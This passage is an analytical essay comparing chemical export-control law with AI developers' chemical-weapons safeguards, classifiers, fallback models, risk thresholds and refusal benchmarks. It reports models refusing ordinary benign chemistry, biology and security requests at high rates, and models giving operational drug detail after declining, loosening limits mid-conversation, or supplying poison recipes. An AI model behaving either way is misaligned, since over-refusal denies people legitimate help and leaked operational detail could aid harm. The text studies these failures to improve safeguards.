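The control list published by the European Commission (2020) also exempts public information and basic research from its rules on nuclear technology, which are otherwise broader because they cover information "directly associated" with listed goods. Governments evidently saw little point in licensing what anyone could already read.

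The public-domain exemption also bears on whether gathering public facts should count as dangerous. According to the European Commission, research does not automatically become subject to control because it includes sensitive information from public sources. If someone first published that information without a required license, that person broke the rules, but later users did not. A developer could cite this to defend a model that summarizes published chemistry, but the exemption concerns legal responsibility and does not establish that a good summary is harmless.

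The exemption does not cover controlled technology that is about to be made public for the first time. In the guidance's example, an author sends an article to an American journal. A general authorization for exports to the United States does not suffice, because readers everywhere will see the article. Before anyone applies for a license, the author should consult the national authority, which may suggest omitting, changing or limiting access to the sensitive passages. According to the guidance, publications rarely meet the threshold in their entirety, and only the parts that do need a license. Having an AI model explain a subject but leave out the operational part is a similar approach.

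Whether information is on the EU's control list doesn't depend on the author's motives, but officials give great weight to the recipient and intended use when they later decide whether to license its export. The EU thus uses a rule to decide which exports to examine and a standard to decide which to allow.

According to the guidance, separate provisions on technical assistance cover repair, testing, assembly and any other technical service intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Article 8 of the EU regulation exempts assistance that only passes on public information or the results of basic scientific research, so an expert whose advice came entirely from textbooks might not need a license to give it. But the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assistance has no such exemption, so the same expert could still break a national law that copies the ban if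 he knowingly helped a chemical weapons program.

A chatbot's answer resembles both a publication and technical assistance. Its content may come entirely from public sources, like that of a review article, but the model tailors it to one person's problem, as a consultant would. A developer that treats answers only as publications will probably allow too much, because it will overlook the help that tailored advice can give, while one that treats them only as consulting may find ordinary explanations suspicious.

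Export controls also have a narrower aim than AI refusals. They mainly restrict technology that leaves the EU, and only a small group of especially sensitive items needs a license to move between member states. They may not cover a poisoner who asks a question in his own country.

### Publishing a warning

In 2020, the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug discovery company, to speak. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they wanted to know how people might misuse the company's kind of software. The software proposes new molecules that might work as medicines, and normally avoids toxic ones. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues used it to look for toxic molecules instead.

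In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. The team described the experiment in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and briefed the White House science office.

Urbina and his colleagues published the general idea, the number of molecules and how long the search took. They withheld details of the method, although the journal's reviewers could see them. They decided not to narrow down the results by computer, and did not make or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University who was not involved, told Scientific American that the team was right to stop once it had demonstrated a possible threat. The team acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how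 to generate them again.

Critics mostly objected that predicting a molecule's toxicity is far from producing a usable weapon. Urbina himself told Chemistry World that the results would include false positives, though he thought there was a real possibility that some of the molecules were as toxic as predicted. In the same article, the chemist Jeffrey Kovac pointed out that existing chemical weapons are very toxic, so it is unclear what difference more toxic ones would make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs, told Scientific American that such programs have repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice.

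The data scientist von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, adds that toxicity is only one of many properties a weapon needs, and that such software cannot reliably judge whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost. He thinks an AI-designed agent is very unlikely ever to pose more than a theoretical threat. His argument is persuasive for 2022 software, but less so for later systems that might help with several of the steps. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought even a tool that only suggests candidates could speed up the work.

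The experiment still supports a narrower claim. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computer-aided cancer drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a medical tool, not that the molecules were toxic. Specialists disagreed about whether this was news. Von Csefalvay writes that almost anyone in the field already knew it, and Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at Cambridge, was more surprised by the field's shock than by the result.

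Urbina said that his field had a blind spot about misuse, and his team called for better ethics training. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, Evans (2022) replies that good intentions and training are not enough, because the culture, funding and politics of their institutions also affect whether researchers ask how others might misuse their work. An AI company that leaves this question to its individual chemists could have the same blind spot.

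The team also proposed screening users before they get access to such models, and limiting how many molecules a user could generate at once. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks regulation is premature until someone shows that the technology would readily help people make weapons. Von Csefalvay fears that regulation would hinder the honest majority and do nothing to stop a determined government.

Those objections are stronger against restricting a whole field's software than against omitting technical details from one article. The omission made the result harder for other scientists to check, but readers could still understand the warning. The omission probably also provided little protection, if von Csefalvay is right that specialists already knew how to do the same thing.

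## The rules AI developers use now

AI companies write general rules because they have to decide in advance how to handle millions of questions, whereas Urbina's team only had to decide what to leave out of one article. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their main public rules on weapons in terms of purpose, detail and severity. They then have to use training and classifiers to apply that wording to particular chemicals.

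### Written policies

Anthropic's usage policy, which binds its customers, comes closest to the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, the weapons clause forbids customers to develop chemical weapons "or their precursors" and to make or illegally acquire dangerous materials or other systems "designed to cause harm." The clause names no chemicals, and that last phrase makes it depend largely on purpose.

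But the clause has no equivalent of the treaty's four permitted purposes. Because so many everyday chemicals count as precursors, a model that applied the ban on developing them literally would refuse to help with much of ordinary industrial chemistry. Anthropic surely doesn't intend that, so someone has to add the exceptions later, in the material that trains the model and its classifiers.

Another provision forbids customers to "circumvent regulatory controls" to acquire weapons or their precursors. This rule depends indirectly on governments' lists of controlled chemicals, because buyers can only circumvent controls that their country has. Buying an unlisted chemical usually circumvents no control, so only the purpose test applies.

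OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior." The first version, from May 2024, barred models from giving instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats. The Verge Today's *OpenAI model spec behavior rules guidelines artificial intelligence* reports that models were by default to provide information that had other reasonable uses or was generally easy to find online. Under that default, a model would probably answer all three of the opening questions about the industrial chemical, including where to buy it, since a supplier's name has legitimate uses and anyone can look it up.

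The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets red lines based on severity. Models should never facilitate "critical and high severity harms," and the examples include terrorism and the creation of "cyber, biological or nuclear weapons." Chemical weapons are not among the examples, though the same passage mentions weapons of mass destruction, a term that normally includes them. It is less clear how the passage applies to a poisoning with one victim. When OpenAI announced a revision that gave users more freedom to explore difficult subjects, it also set a limit on detail, saying that a model should never provide "detailed instructions for building a bomb."

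Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* helps the company decide when a model needs stronger protection, but not how the model should answer a question about disposing of a drum. The company looks for the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. The framework calls this set a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1, which the company published on April 17, 2026, covers three areas of misuse, including CBRN weapons, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

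HaloGuard, a classifier from developers of open-weight models, has rules based on activity, including an entry on acquiring precursors or circumventing chemical controls. Such developers' rules have less force than those of a company that runs its own chatbot, because whoever downloads an open-weight chatbot decides whether to run a classifier beside it. The chatbot's developer can rely only on the model's training.

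These rules are all what Kaplow calls standards. None needs amending when a new chemical appears, but a pharmacist or a student could not use them to predict how a chatbot will treat a particular question.

### From a written rule to a classifier

Anthropic described one way of applying written rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* in 2025, and extended its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The method has five steps:

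1. Staff write a "constitution," a set of rules on which content to allow and which to restrict. For the chemical in the opening example, it might allow an explanation of the hazard label and restrict help with getting around a license check.
2. A language model writes many sample requests and answers for each category, so every sample comes with a label.
3. A smaller model trains on the samples until it can label new text reliably.
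4. Staff check that it catches harmful content, lets harmless content through and withstands attempts to bypass it.
5. Once in service, the classifier screens requests and answers, and triggers a block or another response when it finds restricted content.

Because the classifier learns from examples, it may recognize a suspicious request about a chemical that the constitution never mentions. It may also learn a rule that is too broad, such as treating any question that mentions a toxic chemical as suspicious.

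Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected the classifier to block many harmless requests, but that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and that one observer joked about the model refusing basic questions about human reproduction.

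Over several weeks that summer, staff rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, created new training data from the revised text and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests triggered it. Ordinary questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now get through far more often.

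Professional work in toxicology and molecular design still triggers the classifier, because Anthropic considers it dual use. This could affect the warehouse worker who asks what a chemical does to the lungs, since the answer he gets may depend on whether the classifier labels his question as everyday health information or as toxicology research. Anthropic also sets the classifier to catch some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

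The 85% figure is good evidence that the change helped users, but it does not measure safety. In an invented example, the old classifier stops 1,000 requests a day and the new one stops 150. The reduction is 85% whether the other 850 requests were all harmless or 10 of them came from people planning an attack. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate and no separate figure for chemistry.

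### Answers that stay general

A classifier can only flag content or let it pass, but a chatbot trained with Yuan and colleagues' method can answer in full, give a general answer without operational detail, or decline and suggest something safer.

For the purchasing question, the model first identifies which part of the written policy applies, perhaps a rule on controlled goods, and then what a full answer would contain. It leaves out the names of sellers who ignore the paperwork, because giving them would break the policy. It can still explain that a supplier may ask for a license or a declaration of use, and what kind of office issues licenses. This is enough for an honest buyer to act on, and a poisoner learns little from it except that somebody will check on him.

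This approach avoids the hardest part of a purpose test because the model can give both people the same answer. It depends instead on the model's ability to distinguish general information from operational help.

Models sometimes misapply their developers' rules. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The accompanying *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and protections, reports that the model tended to refuse explicit requests about illegal drugs but then give related operational detail. In one test, it declined to give an injection dose but went on to describe how to make an injection safer.

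Many of these answers actively discouraged drug use, and a public health worker might approve of some of them. Anthropic's graders still counted them as failures because they included procedural detail, under a standard the company calls deliberately conservative. Anthropic trains its models differently than OpenAI does, but any model that gives partial answers could make the same mistake. It can also happen over a conversation, when answers that are each general enough add up to too much detail.

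### Passing the request to a weaker model

With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced another way to handle flagged requests, called a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, classifiers check for requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice of the switch. At launch, this happened with most requests related to biology and chemistry. Anthropic described the safeguards as overly broad and said it hoped to narrow them.

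A fallback makes a false alarm cheaper, because an honest user still gets an answer. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm that an answer would make possible in the wrong hands, and V its value to an honest user. Compared with letting the stronger model answer, a fallback is worthwhile if

p × (H of strong model − H of weak model) > (1 − p) × (V of strong model − V of weak model)

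As an invented example, suppose an honest user values the strong model's answer at 10 and the weak model's at 9, while the possible harm from a harmful request is 100,000 with the strong model and 20,000 with the weak one. Falling back to the weak model takes 1 from the honest user and reduces the possible harm by 80,000, so it is worthwhile if more than about one request in 80,000 is harmful. Refusing takes all 10 from the honest user and reduces the possible harm by 100,000, so it is worthwhile only above about one in 10,000. The developer could therefore justify a much broader classifier if flagged requests went to the weak model than if they were refused.

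The argument fails if the weaker model is nearly as dangerous. With a possible harm of 95,000 instead of 20,000, the fallback is worthwhile only if more than about one request in 5,000 is harmful. Fallbacks suit questions that an older model can answer well, such as how to read a hazard label. They are much less useful to a medicinal chemist, who may need the advanced ability that the developer is withholding.

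The weaker model also keeps changing. By August, Fable 5 was passing requests to Opus 5, which Anthropic had treated as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. In September the company released Opus 5.5, which matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many tests, and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models. An older model is a safer substitute only while its dangerous abilities are substantially weaker, so developers have to test the substitute too.

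Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch, so it does not measure over-refusal. It also covers all three subject areas and averages over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry. If 1% of sessions concerned chemistry and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

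### Thresholds for chemical weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic compares a model's abilities with these thresholds to decide how much protection the model needs. The current version of the policy is 3.4, in effect since July 8 (Anthropic, 2026).

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design, test and deploy a new weapon.

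Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident about whether a model has crossed the lower threshold, so it assumes that its strongest models have and protects them as such. For Mythos 5.1, the measures include classifiers, limits on who can get exemptions from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but not negligible.

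A threshold affects how wide a safety margin the company wants and how much it spends on protection, but it does not determine which questions a model should refuse. Both thresholds concern catastrophes, whereas many OPCW members count poisoning one person as a use of chemical weapons. A model that could help with a single murder but not with a mass attack would reach neither threshold, so protection against that crime depends on the usage policy and the model's ordinary training.

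The higher threshold has become harder to apply. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* described the decision that the model had not reached CB-2 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." The company thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 two weeks earlier. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while under the new text a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and therefore weakens the policy. He also disputes the assumption that a lack of top specialists is the only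 obstacle that matters.

Zvi is right about the wording, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic described almost exactly that case when it assessed Mythos 5 in June. The practical effect is harder to assess, because the company applied expanded safeguards anyway. But when a firm changes a threshold shortly before a close decision, outsiders can't easily tell whether the risk or the measure has changed.

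In the summer of 2025, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. It lowered the rating that fall, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

### Fewer tests for chemistry

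Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together, but the company tests for biological risks much more thoroughly. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, all the automated tests for weapons risks concerned biology. Three related to known weapons: planning how to acquire a virus, answering virology questions that include images, and designing DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. Two more, on RNA sequences and the outer shell of a virus, related to new weapons. In a separate exercise, five biologists worked on defenses against a crop disease with help from AI specialists.

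Some of these tests have numerical thresholds. On the two long virology tasks, for example, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company had no comparable figure for chemical weapons.

Chemistry came up only in red teaming, in which people play an attacker and then judge how much the model helped. Anthropic's experts rated this help, called uplift, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

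The chemistry ratings are so few and so different that it is hard to say how dangerous the model is in that field. The experts may have disagreed because they chose different scenarios, differed in their skill at using the model, or had different ideas about what a textbook already offers. The two higher ratings do suggest that Anthropic can't justify testing chemistry less on the grounds that the model is weaker at it. The company also reports strong results on an organic chemistry benchmark, but this measures general skill, not how much the model would help an attacker.

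An earlier example of the imbalance appears in a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which describes CBRN threat models that focused on biological risks. One plausible reason for this focus is that a pathogen can spread from a small release, while a chemical attack on the same scale would need a large amount of material. That would justify giving biology priority in a framework for catastrophes, but it is a weaker reason for running so few chemistry tests, because Anthropic also has to decide how broad its chemistry safeguards should be.

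MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, concludes that most of Anthropic's decision on CB-2 depends on the weaknesses human testers found in the model, such as poor strategic judgment and a lack of expert-level ideas. The testers also recorded errors of scale and invented dose figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model often caught such errors, while others carried them forward. These errors make the model less reliable for a novice trying to cause harm, but also for a worker who wants to know a safe exposure.

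### Measured refusals and misses

Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 has comparable 2026 refusal figures for several models. The company tested each model with harmful and benign single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The benign requests concerned sensitive subjects but were appropriate to answer. Anthropic ran the tests twice, once on the bare model and once on its consumer product, claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation) includes safety advice.

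The table shows the share of benign requests each model refused and the share of harmful requests where its answer helped with the harm. The second figure is 100% minus Anthropic's reported "harmless response rate".

| Model | Benign refused, bare model | Benign refused, claude.ai | Harmful missed, bare model | Harmful missed, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
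| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | Not available | 2.91% | Not available |

With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 missed less than a tenth as many harmful requests as it did without it, while refusals of benign requests rose from zero to about one in 300. A business that builds its own product on the model does not automatically get the system prompt's protection, though Anthropic's classifiers may catch some of the harmful requests the model misses.

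Most of Fable 5.1's gap with Opus 5 on the bare model came from the partial answers about illegal drugs. Opus 5.5 had a similar problem later that month. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests but was slightly less reliable than Opus 5 on harmful ones, mainly those about illegal substances. These requests are close to the subject of precursor controls and seem harder for current models than the overall averages suggest.

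The tests left out the classifiers and other protections Anthropic adds in production, so the figures do not describe what users experience. Fable 5, for example, refused at most 0.59% of benign requests in the tests, but in its first weeks the classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to another model.

The published averages also don't separate chemistry from the other policy areas. The most specific evidence is a year old. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary from November 2025, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals were mainly in three areas, including chemical weapons. This agrees with the earlier finding in *Constitutional Classifiers* that over-refusal was most noticeable in chemistry, but neither result gives a rate for current models.

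Single requests are also easier to judge than conversations. For its longer tests, Anthropic had policy experts describe an invented user's goals and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. Tested as a bare model, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall but worse on biological weapons. Reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened limits it had already set. A model that has to ask about purpose, as an official would under a catch-all clause, needs to avoid both mistakes.

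Evidence from actual use is less systematic but in some ways more worrying. Hundreds of people have reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or build biological weapons since the summer of 2025. According to The Decoder, some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The report shows that serious misses happened, but not how often, because it doesn't count the requests the model refused. It is also unclear how many of the people meant harm.

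OpenAI suspended the accounts involved but did not report any of the users to the authorities, which the law did not require it to do. Anthropic also acts on patterns of use, not just single answers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development." Scientists' requests look the most like legitimate research, so a classifier that looks at one exchange may have little evidence to judge by.

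Any of these safeguards can fail, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every bypass. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It uses the records to look for attacks spread over many requests and for harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake.

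## Judging the substance and the requested action together

Nearly every chemistry request involves a substance and something the user wants done with it. Under a combined test, the AI judges the two separately and restricts its answer only when both raise concern. A student who asks how a nerve agent affects the body names a dangerous substance but wants only an explanation. A cook who asks where to buy table salt wants to acquire a substance, but an ordinary one. The AI would answer both of them, but it would not tell someone where to buy the nerve agent.

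The test draws on each kind of chemical control. Judging the substance can start from government lists, which are easy to check. Judging the action partly substitutes for a purpose test, but the developer can read the action in the request instead of guessing the user's motive.

### Describing, protecting, making and acquiring

*ChemGuard-MS* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard for AI systems connected to chemical software and laboratory equipment. The safeguard sorts requests into four kinds, and the table shows how these apply to the industrial chemical from the opening example.

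| Kind of request | What the user wants | Example | Restricted if the substance raises concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing | Facts about the substance | What does it do to the lungs? | No |
| Protecting | To prevent or limit harm | How do I dispose of a leftover drum safely? | No |
| Making | To produce or prepare it | How is it made? | Yes |
| Acquiring | To obtain it | Where can I buy it? | Yes |

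Requests for help making or acquiring a chemical are the operational ones. The test settles the hazard and disposal questions immediately, whatever the chemical. The purchasing question remains hard because most people who ask it are honest, but the test would still restrict the answer if the chemical were flagged. But the test limits this difficulty to a much smaller group of requests.

A student who asks how factories produce a chemical may be content with two sentences about the industry, but a long enough description would work as instructions. A developer therefore has to label a request by what a full answer would contain, not by whether the user wrote "explain" or "help me."

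*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of AI models on biology questions, uses a stricter definition of a request that models should refuse. The request must concern a high-risk source and ask for something actionable. Its stated aim must be to increase a harmful property, with no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose, and it must be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that refusal is right. These conditions select clear cases for a test. As an everyday rule, they would spare nearly all honest users from refusal, but a poisoner could get around them by inventing a protective purpose.

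### Topic and vocabulary as poor guides

Models that react to the subject of a request often refuse people who protect others from harm. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts, all with a legitimate purpose, from an American competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. The words may not explain the whole gap, because prompts that contained them may also have concerned more sensitive tasks. The researchers could predict refusals much better from a prompt's overall meaning than from particular words, so the models seem to have responded to a general resemblance to harmful material.

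Newer models show the same weakness in biology. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 fictional requests with a concealed hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused a larger share of the routine tasks. Combinations that refused more tasks of one kind also tended to refuse more of the other (correlation 0.91), which suggests they were reacting to biological language in general.

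One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, the kind of work antivenom developers do. A filter that looks for the word "toxin" may block it. Under a test that considers both the substance and the requested action, the toxin would raise concern but the action would not, so the model would help.

Some models refuse nearly everything in chemistry. *onepot-Bench 0* reports that one of them, Muse Spark 1.1, refused almost every controlled substance but also about 95% of the benign ones, for a combined score of about 23%.

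### The cybersecurity framework

In February 2026, Linder, Segal and colleagues made a similar proposal for computer security in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They argue that developers should judge a request by its technical content instead of its topic or the user's stated intent. In their example, three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions and had a different introduction.

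The framework rates each request on five dimensions:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would contain
- how much the answer would help someone defend a system
- how often legitimate users make such a request

The first two dimensions roughly match the action and the substance in the chemical test. Naming a single supplier contributes less than providing a complete plan, and a highly toxic chemical can do more harm than a mild irritant. The third dimension is uplift, which is low when any novice could have written the answer.

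The last two have no real equivalent in the combined test. It always allows protective requests, but it doesn't consider how useful an operational answer would be. It would treat a request to buy a common solvent the same as a request to buy a chemical that only three laboratories in the world use, if screening flagged both. Linder and colleagues would also count the honest people each refusal affects.

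Two requests for ways to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a type of network device, illustrate the difference. Three older schemes for classifying attacks put both in the same category. The framework rates the Windows request as less risky, less demanding and more common among legitimate users, so a developer could allow it and refuse the other.

Developers using the framework decide which combinations of ratings lead to refusal. In one very strict example, the model answers only if the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate, which the researchers say would block many useful requests. They developed the dimensions by looking for pairs of requests that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. This is a reasonable way to find missing considerations, but it does not test how well a model could apply the dimensions. Experts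 assigned the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed. The framework also applies to each request in isolation, so it can miss an attack spread over several requests.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, grading a request by how much work would remain before someone could misuse the answer. Its 430 tasks involve vulnerable software. Explaining a flaw counts as safe, and building a working attack counts as risky. Demonstrating that the flaw exists falls between the two, so three security experts graded each demonstration from 1 (much work remains) to 4 (almost none does). Grades 1 and 2 counted as safe.

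The grades seem to reflect how much a demonstration helps in building an attack. When the researchers gave an AI model a grade 4 demonstration, it built a working attack in 26 of 27 cases, compared with 15 of 27 without one. With a grade 3 demonstration, its successes rose only from 14 to 17 out of 24.

The experts gave the same grade in only 52.5% of paired ratings, and in about one pair in six they disagreed over whether the demonstration was safe or risky. AI models did worse. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. A developer could grade chemistry answers the same way, but checking the grades would be much harder. Security researchers can attack an isolated copy of a program without hurting anyone, but nobody could responsibly ask volunteers to make a poison.

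### How ChemGuard-MS combines the two judgments

Shao and colleagues examined whether models connect what they know about a substance with what they agree to do. They asked 22 models to identify 100 risky compounds and, in a separate conversation, to help make or obtain them. Models gave substantial operational help 73.2% of the time when they had mentioned a compound's legal status and 77.8% of the time when they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evidently, models do not reliably apply what they know about a substance when they decide what to help with.

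ChemGuard-MS therefore makes the decision outside the chatbot. One part screens the compound by looking it up in official registries and comparing it with chemicals that governments have already listed. The other part is a small language model that labels the requested action. The system then applies a fixed order of rules, which in simplified form are:

1. If the system can't read the compound or settle on a label for the action, it holds the request for review.
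2. If the request is only for description or protection, it allows the request, even for a flagged compound.
3. If the request is operational and the compound is flagged, it blocks the request.
4. If the request is operational and the evidence about the compound is incomplete, it holds the request for review.
5. If the request is operational and complete evidence raises no concern, it allows the request.

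The second rule keeps a dangerous compound's name from blocking an answer about safety. It works only if the action label doesn't depend on the name. In a test of an earlier version, adding the compound's identity to a request changed 11.39% of the model's labels before the researchers trained it for the task and 0.06% afterward.

A developer can also build the two judgments into the chatbot itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMol*, did this with a model that works on molecules, training it to predict separately whether a molecule is hazardous and whether the user wants a usable procedure. The training examples include legitimate requests about hazardous molecules, so the model can learn that a hazard alone is no reason to refuse. The trained model wrongly refused only about 1% of such requests, but it refused 11% to 16% of ordinary tasks, none of which the original model had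 refused. An outside system like ChemGuard-MS doesn't change the chatbot's own abilities and makes it easier to tell which judgment was wrong.

### Screening for chemicals before governments list them

A registry misses chemicals that nobody has listed yet, and drug traffickers exploit this by switching to replacements. ChemGuard-MS tries to recognize related chemicals that aren't listed by measuring how closely a compound resembles listed ones in structure and in nine properties, such as molecular weight.

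To decide how much resemblance is suspicious, the system compares each score with the scores of 6,528 background compounds:

tail probability = (1 + number of background compounds that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + 6,528)

If 64 background compounds score as high as the compound in question, the result is 65 ÷ 6,529, or about 1%. The system combines the structure and property results into one score. The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a second background group would exceed it.

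The system was tested on 132 past US government decisions to list a compound. For each decision, it was given only the earlier listings, to see whether it would have flagged the new compound. Twenty-five cases had too few earlier listings to produce a score. The system flagged 90 of the other 107, or 84%. If the 25 unscored cases count as misses, the share falls to 68%.

The system flagged 57 of the 58 compounds whose core structure had appeared in an earlier listing, but only 33 of the 49 with new core structures. Structural screening therefore seems to work much like family scheduling, in that it covers close relatives well but is much less dependable for new structures. The test also leaves out any dangerous compound that the government never listed, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the method works.

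The researchers tried adding predictions of how compounds act on 12 targets in the human body, such as opioid receptors. With these predictions, the system flagged 89 compounds instead of 90. It flagged one new compound but missed two that it had flagged before, because the extra scores also rose for harmless compounds and they had to change the threshold to keep false alarms at 5%.

Chatbots appear to have a similar difficulty with unfamiliar substances. *onepot-Bench 0* reports that GPT-5.5 had a combined score of about 85% on established controlled substances but only about 67% on designer drugs. It suggests that such models may have memorized which substances are controlled without understanding the possible harm.

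### What the combined rule blocked and allowed

The main test of ChemGuard-MS paired 492 compounds with 64 request templates, half of which were operational. The risk group was 82 compounds that the US government listed after 2016. The other 410 were reference compounds representing ordinary chemistry.

| Requests | Number | Blocked | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, risk compounds | 2,624 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
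| Operational, reference compounds | 13,120 | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
| Descriptive or protective, all compounds | 15,744 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 98.3% |

The system did not automatically allow any operational request about a risk compound, and it allowed every protective request. This is a much better balance than the general-purpose models achieved in the biology and cybersecurity tests, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

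The 93.9% block rate is less precise than 2,624 requests would suggest, because the system treated all 32 operational requests for each compound the same way. It blocked them for 77 of the 82 risk compounds and held them for the other five. Counting compounds rather than requests gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 97%. The registry also contributed to the flags for 59 of the 77 compounds, so in those cases the system was partly looking up chemicals on the kind of list the researchers had chosen them from. When it could use only what was known before each compound was listed, it blocked 83.2% of operational requests in the cases it could score and held the rest.

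All 269 descriptive requests that the system wrongly stopped or held came from two templates. One was a request to explain the fields of an existing approval record for acquiring a sample, and the other was a request to edit a factual summary. Both contain operational words but ask only for help with a document. More training examples of office work might fix this, but the combined test is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and the developers had trained the system specifically to avoid it.

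Chemists would notice the other error more, when the system stops or delays legitimate requests. It stopped or held 25.1% of operational requests about the 410 reference compounds. It blocked only 17 compounds as suspicious and held another 86 because their identity or source records needed checking. With better records, the system could release many of the 86 without changing its screening threshold. Until then, a chemist who wanted help making an ordinary compound would have to wait about one time in five.

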